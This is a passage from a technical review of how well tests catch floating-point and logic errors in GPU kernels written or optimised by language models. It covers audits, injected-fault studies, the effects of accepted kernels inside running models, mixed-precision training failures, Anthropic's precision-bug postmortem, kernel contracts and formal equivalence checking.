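Shah and Shrestha reply that the reference defines the task, because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular piece of PyTorch code. If that code passes on a NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the kernel has changed the program's behaviour, even if someone might prefer the new behaviour. They also give a practical reason for passing on NaNs. While they were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, an error in one formula made the model's internal values grow until a NaN appeared near step 250. They found the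 mistake because their kernels passed the NaN on.

This is a good answer for ReLU, where matching PyTorch takes almost no extra computation. It is less convincing when a kernel loses a NaN by skipping unnecessary work. Suppose a task multiplies a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 5 by a matrix that has a NaN in its first row and a finite value b directly below it. The full multiplication computes 0 × NaN + 5 × b for b's position, which is NaN. A faster kernel multiplies each row by its diagonal entry and returns 5 × b. It gives the same result for all finite inputs that don't overflow, and many engineers would call it a good optimisation, but the check rejects it.

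The tolerance-free checks therefore avoid arguments about thresholds, but people can still disagree about what the task requires. Readers who accept the reply can use the 39.5% figure, while those who think NaN behaviour should count only if the task mentions it should use the 8.7% figure.

### CUDA kernels from Sakana AI

The same verifier gave a weaker result on a second collection, the archive of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA instead of Triton. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels that are marked as correct in the archive. All of them failed at least one check, mostly because they support only FP32 and the verifier also tests 16-bit inputs. Since the kernels were never claimed to support 16-bit formats, they excluded these failures, which left 43 kernels (20.2%) that failed for other reasons.

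Of these, 37 failed on other tensor shapes, nine on subnormals, four on repeated runs and one on ordinary values, with some failing more than one check. Non-finite values, the main problem in the Triton collection, don't appear in this breakdown. The 34.2% rate may therefore reflect Triton's defaults, the language model used or the selection of tasks, and may not hold for AI-written kernels in general.

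### Seeded bugs and calibrated tolerances

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* is often cited alongside this audit, but it can show only which bugs a test catches, not how common they are, because its author, Dipankar Sarkar, wrote the faulty kernels himself. Its FP64 comparison caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty attention kernel, the method caught all ten faulty kernels on five types of GPU and accepted all 16 correct ones.

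All ten are plain bugs, not changes to the floating-point arithmetic. One kernel omits a factor of 0.5, two omit a square root, and a matrix multiplication overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. A softmax kernel is wrong only for some row lengths. It processes a row of three elements in a block of four and fills the empty place with 0 instead of −∞. For the row (1, 1, 1), it therefore divides by 3e + 1 instead of 3e and returns 0.297 instead of 0.333. A row of 256 elements leaves no empty place, so the result is correct.

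In a companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tried to improve detection by setting better tolerances. For each operation and number format, he ran a correct kernel many times, recorded the largest error in each run, and set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For an attention kernel in FP16, this reduced the absolute tolerance from 0.05 to about 0.00002.

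| | Hand-picked tolerances | Calibrated tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs of faulty kernels that the test flagged | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
| Test runs of correct kernels that the test flagged | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

The gain was largest for the softmax bugs that depend on row length. In FP16, the share of failing runs for one kernel with such a bug rose from 28% to 66%. Some false alarms are expected because the method deliberately ignores the largest 5% of the errors that correct kernels make.

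Calibration has other limits. It requires a known correct kernel for each operation, and another correct kernel that adds in a different order might have larger errors. Sarkar also collected all the data on one type of GPU. *Beyond atol and rtol* computes the allowed error from the reference program and its precision plan, so it doesn't need a known correct kernel.

### Which injected faults a closeness test misses

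Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used a far larger set of artificial faults and sorted them by type. Language models wrote CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks, and the researchers accepted those that matched the official reference in automatic tests. They then used fixed rules to insert faults, for example by replacing a plus with a minus. They kept 7,384 faults for which they found at least one valid input that made the kernel fail. KernelBench's five random inputs, with a tolerance of 10⁻², missed 16.9% of these faults.

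| Type of fault | Example | Faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two dimensions swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties resolved differently | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last elements of a row dropped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads don't wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | FP16 accumulator, fast-math | 271 | 78.6% |

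The closeness test caught more than nine out of ten arithmetic mistakes but only about one in five precision faults. The faults were artificial, so these rates don't show how often language models make each kind of mistake.

Better inputs can catch most of the faults that random inputs miss. Du and colleagues chose one or two inputs for each task to expose as many faults as possible. The best pairs caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for five random inputs. The pairs still caught 94.8% of faults that the team had not used in choosing the inputs.

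Harsher inputs can also make a test reject correct kernels. In a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 increases the rounding error while the terms still largely cancel, so a correct kernel's error can exceed the tolerance. Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's test from its description and found that their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar reported no false alarms, so the rebuilt version may use larger inputs than the original.

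### Library calls in KernelAudit

Two audits from November 2026 also report high failure rates, but most of the failures are unrelated to floating-point arithmetic. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) examined 716 kernels and six of the tests researchers use to accept or reject them. Among accepted kernels with a conclusive audit result, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the acceptance test.

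Kernels most often failed the audit because they called an existing library for the main calculation, which the audit's rules required the author to write. There were 313 such cases, compared with 118 kernels with wrong outputs. To test whether a library call affects the kernel's final output, the audit replaces the call's result with random noise and checks whether the output changes.

A kernel that calls PyTorch's own matrix multiplication can return exactly the right bits, so comparing outputs cannot catch it. Whether the call breaks a rule depends on the task. Li and colleagues note that the original prompts for their main collections contained no general ban on library calls. Human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library calls, estimated failure rates of 44.2% to 51.6% for the two main collections, lower than the audit's 56.1% to 70.8%. Only 4.0% to 10.1% of the accepted kernels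 in those collections had wrong outputs.

That share is much lower than Shah and Shrestha's 62.1%, partly because KernelAudit doesn't check for the same defects. It leaves a kernel undecided if the reference output contains a NaN or an infinity, and it doesn't record which precision the kernel used while running. It did find two kernels that returned FP16 where the task expected FP32, and one that returned a NaN or an infinity where the reference was finite.

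KernelAudit also measured how often the tests made the opposite error, rejecting kernels that had passed the audit. Each of the six tests rejected between 9 and 21 of these 172 kernels. The test with the tightest tolerance, 10⁻⁵, rejected the most, although some rejections happened because a test could not run the kernel.

### Finite inputs and 16-bit formats in KernelMutate

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the same group's second audit, compared ways of choosing test inputs. The group collected 838 CUDA kernels, of which 548 passed a test with five random inputs and an FP32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and then tested those 548 more thoroughly.

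| Further tests | Accepted kernels that failed in FP32 |
|---|---|
| 32 random inputs from the usual distribution | 3 |
| 32 inputs from eight different distributions | 113 |
| 32 inputs with zeros, extreme values and similar cases | 132 |
| All tests together | 136 (24.8%) |

Drawing more inputs from the same distribution exposed very few additional faulty kernels, consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' earlier comparison of 5 and 100 inputs. Changing the distribution exposed about 40 times as many.

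Another 362 kernels (66.1%) failed only on FP16 or BF16 inputs. Including the FP32 failures, 91% of the accepted kernels failed at least one test. That figure is misleading because 359 of the 362 did not run on 16-bit inputs, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that the kernels' authors had promised to support them.

Of the 136 kernels that failed in FP32, 41 had NaNs or infinities in the wrong positions. Those 41 are 7.5% of the accepted kernels, compared with 34.2% in Shah and Shrestha's audit. The tests are not equivalent, because KernelMutate uses only finite inputs. It can detect a kernel that overflows where the reference doesn't, but not one that mishandles a NaN in its input.

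In one of the 41 cases, the replacement's result is arguably better. The task divides a whole tensor by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared elements. If all elements are subnormal, their squares round to zero, so the reference divides by zero. The replacement adds 10⁻¹² before taking the square root and returns finite numbers. For the tensor size in the test, the replacement used PyTorch instead of its own CUDA kernel, so the difference came from the formula, not the kernel.

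KernelMutate also casts doubt on Sarkar's seeded bugs as evidence against KernelBench's test. Li and colleagues adapted 11 testing methods to his collection, and every method caught all ten bugs. The simplest method used five random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻². Some of the bugs are easy to catch this way. For example, a kernel that omits a factor of 0.5 returns twice the correct value, which is far outside that tolerance unless the output is close to zero.

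### Floating-point changes and plain bugs

The failure rates in these audits are hard to compare because they combine different kinds of defects. The table separates the cases whose type is reasonably clear.

| Audit | Floating-point changes | Plain bugs | Unsupported features or broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha | Non-finite positions (868), no FP32 total (352), subnormals (238) | Reused output memory (25), output on the wrong device (45) | – |
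| Sarkar | None | All 10 seeded bugs | – |
| KernelAudit | FP16 output instead of FP32 (2) | Most wrong outputs | Library calls (313) |
| KernelMutate | Non-finite positions (41) | ReLU that overwrites its own input | No 16-bit support (359) |

The 126 kernels that failed because they gave different bits across five runs may have used atomic additions, which only change the rounding. They may instead have had a bug in which one thread read a value before another had finished writing it, which can produce completely wrong numbers. Shah and Shrestha's check doesn't distinguish between these causes, but the size of the difference between two runs would usually help to tell them apart.

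Finite errors are just as ambiguous. In KernelMutate, one kernel exceeded the tolerance in 403 of 277 million output elements, by at most 0.00023, on very large inputs. A valid change in the order of additions could explain that. The ReLU in the table returned the right output but replaced the negative numbers in its input with zeros. This changed about half of the 1.6 billion input elements, some by more than 5,000, so any later step that needed the original data would get wrong values. A test that uses only positive inputs would not detect this error.

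## What accepted differences do inside a running model

A kernel's error matters to a user only if it changes what the model does. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring token will produce the same text if every score shifts slightly, unless the top two scores are almost equal. An audit that tests kernels in isolation can't show whether an error will change the text.

In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) put 1,160 published kernels into 13 working models. All the kernels had passed a closeness test with KernelBench's later tolerances. Most changed few or no outputs, but in 11 evaluations the model's accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points.

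### Replacing one operation at a time

The kernels came from KernelBench's public leaderboard and from CUDA-L1, a system that uses reinforcement learning to optimise CUDA code. The models included Qwen3 and Gemma 4 language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers. In each evaluation, the researchers chose one operation in one model, such as the softmax in attention, and replaced every instance of it with an accepted kernel. They changed nothing else, ran the original and modified models on the same 256 to 3,612 inputs, and compared the final outputs. They discarded any evaluation in which the model fell back on its original kernel, leaving 2,739 evaluations.

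They counted two kinds of event:

- An output change is a final output that differs from the original model's, such as another multiple-choice option, numerical answer or image label.
- A negative flip is an output change that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

One BF16 kernel that approximates GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, passes the closeness test. But when it replaced GELU throughout the image classifier ViT-Base, the model's label for one picture changed from "sea lion" to "weasel".

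| Result | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| At least one output change | 55.28% |
| At least one negative flip | 41.66% |
| At most 1% of outputs changed | 77.8% |
| More than half of outputs changed | 0.9% (24) |
| Accuracy exactly the same | 58.2% |
| Accuracy within 0.5 points of the original | 94.7% |
| Accuracy more than 50 points lower | 0.4% (11) |

The first two figures count an evaluation even if only one of its thousands of outputs changed. The median share of changed outputs was 0.07%. Large changes in accuracy were rare. Accuracy fell by more than one point in 64 evaluations, with a median loss of 12.6 points, and rose by more than one point in eight, with a median gain of 1.17 points.

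The overall median also combines very different tasks and number formats. The next table shows the median share of changed outputs for five cases. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, GSM8K of mathematical word problems, and LibriSpeech of recorded speech.

| Model and task | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-V2 images | 0% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
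| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0% | 2.40% | 18.00% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, GSM8K | 0% | 5.90% | 33.45% |
| Wav2Vec2, LibriSpeech (harder set) | 0% | – | 35.94% |

The model solves a GSM8K problem by writing out a chain of tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it. For Qwen3-8B in BF16, the median kernel changed 18% of the answers but turned only 2.8% from right to wrong, and the median change in accuracy was −0.2 points. Most of the changed answers must therefore have gone from one wrong answer to another.

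The optimised kernels may not have caused all of these changes, because a different batch size can also change text generated in BF16, as described above. Wang and colleagues report no control in which they ran the original model twice or used a second trusted kernel. Without one, the 55.28% figure measures how often outputs change after a replacement, but not how much worse the accepted kernels are than ordinary ones.

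### The kernels that broke their models

Six of the 11 largest losses occurred in ConvNeXT, an image classifier, and the other five in Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU. Of the 64 losses above one point, 35 came from ConvNeXT's linear layers or the output layers of two Gemma models. Without those 35 evaluations, the average loss across the study would fall from 0.44 points to less than 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested three kernels for ConvNeXT's linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. On ImageNet-V2, two of the kernels worsened the model's results by almost exactly the same amount in every number format, while the third did not worsen them.

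| | Two harmful kernels | Harmless kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels changed | 68.5% to 68.7% | About 0% |
| Change in accuracy | About −52 points | 0 |
| Average difference in the model's final scores, across FP32, FP16 and BF16 | 0.8035 to 0.8045 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.9 × 10⁻³ |

Judging by the last row, rounding probably doesn't explain the harmful kernels' differences. Rounding errors should differ greatly between FP32 and BF16. The harmless kernel's differences change by a factor of about 12,000 between the two formats, but the harmful kernels' differences hardly change.

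All three kernels compute the same dot product and write it to the same place. Their source code differs mainly in which axis of the GPU's thread grid covers the rows of the output and which covers the columns. This affects which thread computes each element and how the threads access memory.

For one of the harmful evaluations, Wang and colleagues ran the original and replacement kernels side by side on identical inputs. ConvNeXT calls the operation 72 times per batch of images, and the outputs differed in 66 of those calls. The first difference was tiny, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ on average and at most 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. They don't report the sizes of the later differences, so one of those calls may have produced a large error. An indexing or memory error that occurs only for some matrix shapes would fit the evidence better than rounding, but they don't establish the cause.

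Gemma's output layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. On MMLU in FP16, two of the three kernels for this layer produced a NaN or an infinity among the answer options' scores for 840 of 1,000 questions. The model had no valid prediction for those questions, and accuracy fell by 59.5 points. The third kernel changed no answers.

A closeness test rejects a NaN or infinity where the reference is finite, so the two kernels must have returned finite numbers on the test inputs. The worst result in the study, a fall from 67.0% to 5.5%, occurred in BF16, which has almost the range of FP32, so overflow, though a plausible cause in FP16, can't easily explain it. Even in FP32, Gemma-4-E4B lost up to 13 points on MMLU, apparently with kernels for the same layer. These failures look more like bugs that the test inputs didn't trigger than rounding errors too small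 to reject.

### Near-ties

Most of the mild changes occur because rounding can change the answer when two options have nearly equal scores. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 31% and option B 30%. Their raw scores, before softmax, differ by 0.033. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the scores are around 20, a single rounding can make them equal or reverse their order. If A had 90% and B had 5%, the scores would differ by 2.9, and an error would have to be about 90 times as large to change the answer.

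To measure the effect of such near-ties, Wang and colleagues calculated the difference between the two highest probabilities for every input in 1,863 of the evaluations. They called an input "low-margin" if this difference was below 0.05. In the 789 evaluations where at most 1% of outputs changed, 11.3% of inputs were low-margin, but they accounted for 95.5% of the changed outputs.

The table shows how often an output changed, depending on the original margin.

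| Outputs changed in the evaluation | Evaluations | Margin below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 789 | 2.78% | 0.09% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1% to 10% | 144 | 8.24% | 0.80% | 0.06% | 0% |
| More than 10% | 35 | 90.23% | 85.20% | 79.39% | 62.36% |

No output with a margin of 0.5 or more changed in the first two groups, but most did in the third. The third group has 35 evaluations, the same number as the large losses in ConvNeXT's linear layers and Gemma's output layer, and they are probably the same ones. If so, the changes in the mild group came from small errors affecting near-ties, while those in the severe group came from kernels that had stopped working properly.

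A near-tie between two options can matter, since one of them may be correct and a tiny error can then cause a negative flip. In the mild group, however, about 97% of low-margin outputs stayed the same.

### Equal noise in different layers

Real kernels differ in many ways at once, so Wang and colleagues also ran 6,928 evaluations with artificial errors. They kept the original kernel and added random noise to every element of its output, with a random sign and a magnitude between a tenth of a chosen limit and the full limit. For FP16 and BF16, the largest limit was 10⁻², the same as KernelBench's absolute tolerance for those formats.

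The effect depended heavily on which operation received the noise. For Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in FP16, with the largest limit, noise in the normalisation step after attention changed 73.6% of the answers, while the same noise in the output layer changed none.

| Operation that received the noise | Correct answers turned wrong (share of all answers) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after attention | 53.0% | −47.0 points |
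| Softmax in attention | 12.8% | −7.9 points |
| Linear layers | 1.9% | −1.2 points |
| Output layer | 0% | 0 |

A tolerance of 10⁻² is strict for one operation and very loose for another within the same model, and arithmetic explains much of the difference. Noise of 0.01 in the output layer can change the gap between two final scores by only a few hundredths, which matters only if the options are almost tied. The softmax in attention produces weights that add up to 1, so in a row of 500 tokens the average weight is 0.002, a fifth of the tolerance. Normalisation runs throughout the model, so noise enters repeatedly and later layers process it, whereas the output layer runs last.

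More noise didn't always change more outputs. In 670 of the 1,299 combinations of model, operation, format and dataset, the number of changes fell at least once as the noise increased. In one test of Wav2Vec2, raising the noise limit from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ reduced the number of changed transcripts from 87 to 73 out of 256 (33.98% to 28.52%). Such reversals are unsurprising when most changes occur at near-ties, because different noise can change the outputs for different inputs. The tests used only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is chance.

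The noise experiments also helped to predict the effects of real kernels. A statistical model trained only on the noise results flagged 61% to 91% of the kernel replacements that reduced accuracy by more than 0.5 points, depending on how many output changes and negative flips the researchers allowed. They chose parts of this evaluation after seeing the results, including a sampling seed from 128 candidates, so the model may do worse on new kernels. It was also trained only on independent random noise, whereas a real kernel's errors may all have the same sign.

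### Infinity as an alarm during training

Errors in training can carry over from one step to the next, so some training programs guard against bad updates by checking for infinities and NaNs. This check works only if the kernels pass those values on.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, loss scaling. FP16 rounds any gradient below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large scale before calculating the gradients, which enlarges them all by the same factor, and divides them by that scale before updating the weights. With a scale of 65,536, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.00066, which FP16 can store.

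If the scale is too large, gradients overflow. A gradient of 1.5 becomes 98,304, above FP16's maximum of 65,504, so the result is infinity. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.cuda.amp.grad_scaler* shows how the program responds:

1. It starts with a scale of 65,536 and checks the gradients for infinities and NaNs at every step.
2. If it finds any, it skips the update, "so the params themselves remain uncorrupted", and halves the scale.
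3. After 2,000 consecutive steps without any, it doubles the scale.

The program keeps raising the scale until something overflows. According to PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision examples*, it skips a step every several hundred iterations, too rarely to slow training noticeably. Infinity is a normal signal here and doesn't mean the kernel has failed.

Suppose a kernel limits its output to ±65,504 to avoid overflow. With a loss scale of 65,536, a gradient of 1.5 becomes 98,304, which the kernel reduces to 65,504. Dividing by the scale then gives about 1.0 instead of 1.5. Because the output contains no infinity, the program applies the wrong gradient and counts the step as clean. After 2,000 such steps it doubles the scale, and the same gradient comes out as about 0.5. After another 2,000 it comes out as about 0.25. As the scale continues to grow, the kernel clips more and more gradients.

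A kernel can also hide an error before the program calculates any gradients. If a ReLU kernel replaces a NaN with 0, the loss and all the gradients may be ordinary numbers. The closeness test's usual inputs would not reveal the problem in either kernel.

Shah and Shrestha found that lost NaNs and infinities were the most common defect in their audit. They warn that a kernel with this defect turns an error in training into "silent data corruption". The danger follows from the way loss scaling works, but their audit tested only forward passes. They did not train models with the faulty kernels or document a training run that failed for this reason.

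Most large language models are now trained in BF16, whose wide range makes loss scaling unnecessary. Such runs don't depend on this alarm, but BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16, which can cause a different kind of failure.

### Rounding errors with the same sign

For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2, a small language model, could train normally in BF16 for several thousand steps before its loss suddenly shot up. This happened with FlashAttention but not with standard attention. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the failure to rounding errors that nearly all had the same sign.

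They recorded the training data from a failed run and replayed it while changing one part of the calculation at a time. Using FlashAttention only in the second of the model's 12 layers was enough to cause the failure. Calculating the attention output in FP32 prevented it, even with everything else in BF16. They then reconstructed the chain of causes:

1. Attention subtracts the largest score in a row before taking exponentials, so the token with that score gets a weight of exactly 1 (before the weights are divided by their sum). If several tokens share the largest score, several weights are exactly 1.
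2. The kernel multiplies each weight by a stored value and adds the products. In some positions nearly all the values are negative, so it adds several negative BF16 numbers at full size. Their sum often falls halfway between two BF16 numbers.
3. The kernel adds in FP32, and the remaining small negative terms push the sum just past the halfway point. Rounding to BF16 then makes the result too negative.
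4. The backward pass multiplies the output by its gradient, which also tends to be negative in those positions. The resulting errors are mostly positive.
5. These errors change the attention weights in a similar direction at each training step. They build up instead of cancelling, until the weights become too large and the loss explodes.

In one of Qiu and Yao's examples, the sum is −4.70399. This lies between the BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875, just past the halfway point of −4.703125, so it rounds to −4.71875, with an error of 0.0148. KernelBench's BF16 tolerance would allow an error of 0.057 for a result of this size, but a stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because −4.71875 is the correctly rounded answer. Any element-wise test that accepts BF16 output has to accept each such error, even if thousands of them have the same sign.

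When several tokens share a positive largest score, Qiu and Yao's fix subtracts a number larger than that score, so that no weight is exactly 1. If the largest score is 3, for example, the kernel subtracts 6 from every score in the row. In exact arithmetic this leaves the attention output unchanged, because the same factor cancels when the kernel divides by the sum of the weights. With this change, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without the failure, and a larger version trained for 100,000.

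The experiments are convincing for this one failure, which also appeared on three types of hardware. Qiu and Yao caution that their explanation may not apply to larger models or to other architectures and formats, and that their remedy addresses only this type of rounding error.

### Training and inference that round in different places

A correct kernel can also destabilise training if another part of the system rounds differently. One example is the mismatch described above between the program that generates answers in reinforcement learning and the one that updates the weights. Qi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to BF16 and recommend FP16, which has eight times the precision. In their experiments, switching to FP16 made training more stable with several algorithms and model families.

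Switching to FP16 brings back loss scaling, which needs kernels that preserve infinities. It may also bring back overflow. According to PyTorch, models trained in BF16 are often incompatible with FP16 because their values can exceed its range. Qi and colleagues argue that range matters less after pre-training because the size of a model's weights and internal values is already settled. Their successful runs support this for the models they tested, but don't show that it holds for every BF16 model.

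Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, show that BF16 can work if both programs round in the same places. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with and without compilation, which combines several operations into one kernel. A combined kernel can keep intermediate results in FP32, whereas separate kernels store them in BF16. Training was stable when both programs or neither used compilation, but collapsed when only one did.

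One affected operation is rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, using expressions such as x·cos θ − y·sin θ. If the two products are 1.003 and 0.999, a combined kernel subtracts them in FP32 and returns about 0.004, while separate kernels first round both products to 1 in BF16 and return 0. Both are reasonable implementations of the formula, and KernelBench's BF16 tolerance allows the difference.

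Ke and colleagues then changed only this part of the training program, so that it kept its intermediate results in FP32 as the inference program did. This prevented the collapse in all four models they tested and made the training computation about 1% to 2% slower. The overall disagreement between the two programs' token probabilities fell by only 3.4% to 22.1% in the three models measured. As in the noise experiments, the location of a difference mattered more than its overall size. The result also weakens the claim that BF16's low precision is the root cause, although FP16 may still be the easier remedy when engineers can't find the mismatched operation.

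### A missing token at Anthropic

A mismatch of this kind also occurred in a commercial service. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and another made the models produce out-of-place characters, such as Thai words in English text. Only the third was related to floating-point precision.

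Claude calculates the probabilities of the next token in BF16. On Google's TPU chips, a setting called `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which was on by default, let the compiler convert some of these operations to FP32 to run faster. Some steps therefore compared BF16 probabilities while others compared FP32 ones, and the most probable token could differ between them.

Suppose the highest token probability is 0.4010 in FP32, which rounds to 0.4004 in BF16. A closeness test would accept either value in place of the other. But if one step finds the maximum in FP32 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability reaches that maximum, the second step discards the most probable token. Anthropic confirms that the most probable token sometimes dropped out, but it doesn't give numbers or describe the comparison in this detail.

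Anthropic noticed the missing token in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second error. The program used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiled version returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failure changed with unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

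An attempt to fix the precision mismatch exposed a separate bug, which directly caused the bad answers in August. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Its engineers rolled back the change, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and moved more of the operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed.

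Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that picks one bad token may still reach the right answer, so a benchmark that scores only final answers can miss a fault that users notice in the text. The company said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

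## Written contracts and formal proofs

Whether a floating-point change counts as an error depends on what the kernel is supposed to guarantee, and few kernels come with a written guarantee. Veit gives the example of a kernel that "supports FP8", an 8-bit format. One such kernel might keep its running total in FP16, another might keep it in FP32, and a third might silently switch to BF16 for awkward shapes. All three fit the description, but their outputs can differ by more than 1%. Veit therefore proposes that developers write a contract for each operation and use it to settle discrepancies between kernels.

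### What a kernel contract contains

Veit's contracts have eight parts. The identifier names the contract, and the scope lists the operations it covers. The precondition limits the inputs, the postcondition relates the output to a reference, and the tolerance sets how far the two may differ. The reference oracle is the computation that defines the right answer, often the same operation in higher precision. The measurement protocol describes the test. The violation signature describes how a failure typically looks, such as outputs that are wrong only above a certain input size.

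Veit defines twelve classes of contract in four families, which Shah and Shrestha's audit turned into runnable checks:

- precision, including accumulators and subnormals
- ordering and determinism
- changes that compilers introduce, such as fusing operations
- exceptional values, such as NaNs, infinities and out-of-range indexes

Veit keeps the contracts separate because a kernel can satisfy one and break another. For instance, a kernel that uses atomic additions often meets its error bound but breaks a guarantee of bit-identical output.

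A contract also has to be testable. Veit requires three implementations for each one: a baseline that fails even basic tests, a bad kernel that passes basic tests but violates the contract, and a good kernel that passes everything. If the measurement protocol doesn't distinguish the bad kernel from the good one, either the contract or the protocol needs to be fixed.

### A contract for a sum

A contract for adding up to 4,096 FP32 numbers, based on Veit's classes, could read as follows:

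- **Inputs:** Finite inputs are at most 10³⁰ in magnitude, so no partial sum can overflow.
- **Order:** The kernel may add the numbers in any order, provided that each passes through fewer than 128 additions.
- **Accumulator:** Every partial sum is in FP32 or a wider format.
- **NaN and infinity:** The result is NaN if any input is NaN or if both infinities occur. If only one of the infinities occurs, the result is that infinity.
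- **Repeatability:** The result has the same bits on every run with the same GPU and software.
- **Error:** For finite inputs, the result is within 128 · u · Σ|xᵢ| of the exact sum.

The error limit follows from the order and accumulator clauses, together with the summation bound given earlier. For 4,096 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit allows an error of about 0.016, whereas KernelBench's FP32 tolerance allows about 0.2. The contract doesn't specify the sign of a zero result, so the kernel may return +0 or −0.

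| Change to the kernel | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise summation in a fixed order | Yes | Each number passes through at most 12 additions |
| Atomic additions in a varying order | No | The bits can change between runs |
| FMA | Yes | A plain sum has no products to fuse, so nothing changes |
| Fast-math: reassociation | Sometimes | The compiler's order must stay within the limit |
| Fast-math: no NaNs, no infinities | No | The compiler may mishandle inputs that the contract covers |
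| Fast-math: no signed zeros | Yes | The contract leaves the sign of zero open |
| Fast-math: flush to zero | No | A row of positive subnormals would add up to 0 |
| FP16 or BF16 accumulator | No | The contract requires at least FP32 |
| Rounding the inputs to TF32 | No | This alone can cause 64 times the permitted error |

Other operations would need different clauses. A contract for a dot product could allow FMAs, because they reduce the number of roundings. A contract for x² − y² might require exactly 0 when x equals y, which would rule out FMAs.

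The TF32 row shows why Veit's rule about bad kernels is useful. Suppose a kernel sums 4,096 numbers on a tensor core by multiplying them by a vector of ones in TF32. If the numbers are random and between 0 and 1, the error is typically about 0.007, so the kernel usually passes even the contract's limit of 0.016. A protocol that uses only such inputs is too weak. A better one would also include 4,096 copies of 1 + 2⁻¹², which TF32 rounds to 1. The kernel would then return 4,096 instead of 4,097, an error of 1 where the contract allows only 0.03.

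### Proofs over the real numbers

Unlike a test, which can only sample the inputs that a contract covers, a proof can cover all of them. Most recent proof systems for GPU kernels simplify the task by treating floating-point numbers as exact real numbers.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which compares two kernels after compilation to PTX. Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs, and then determines whether the formulas are equal. It also checks for data races, in which one thread uses a memory location while another may be changing it. The tensor sizes must be fixed in advance. Volta can verify convolutions, matrix multiplications and attention, and it took less than three minutes to check the formulas in each benchmark.

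Their worked example compares two softmax kernels. The first divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The second, which FlashAttention uses, keeps track of the largest number so far and subtracts it before taking exponentials. For two inputs with maximum M, its first output is

exp(x₁ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(M) gives the first kernel's formula, so Volta correctly reports that the kernels are equivalent over the real numbers. In FP32, however, e¹⁰⁰ overflows, as described earlier, so the first kernel returns NaN when a row contains 100.

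Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, applied the same approach to 2,408 production kernels from 41 open-source projects. Their checker proved 1,698 equivalent to a reference for at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. It rejected 499 that used features it doesn't support, flagged 197 as possibly faulty and ran out of time on 14. Vu and Tan identified 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Volta detected nine of the 82.

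Six of the bugs caused errors smaller than the tolerance. One normalisation kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant, and later recovers the variance from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel adds ε instead, so its result is too large by 2ε. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and the variance is 1, the error is a tenth of what KernelBench's FP32 test allows. A proof over the real numbers needs no tolerance, so it can detect any difference between the two formulas, however small.

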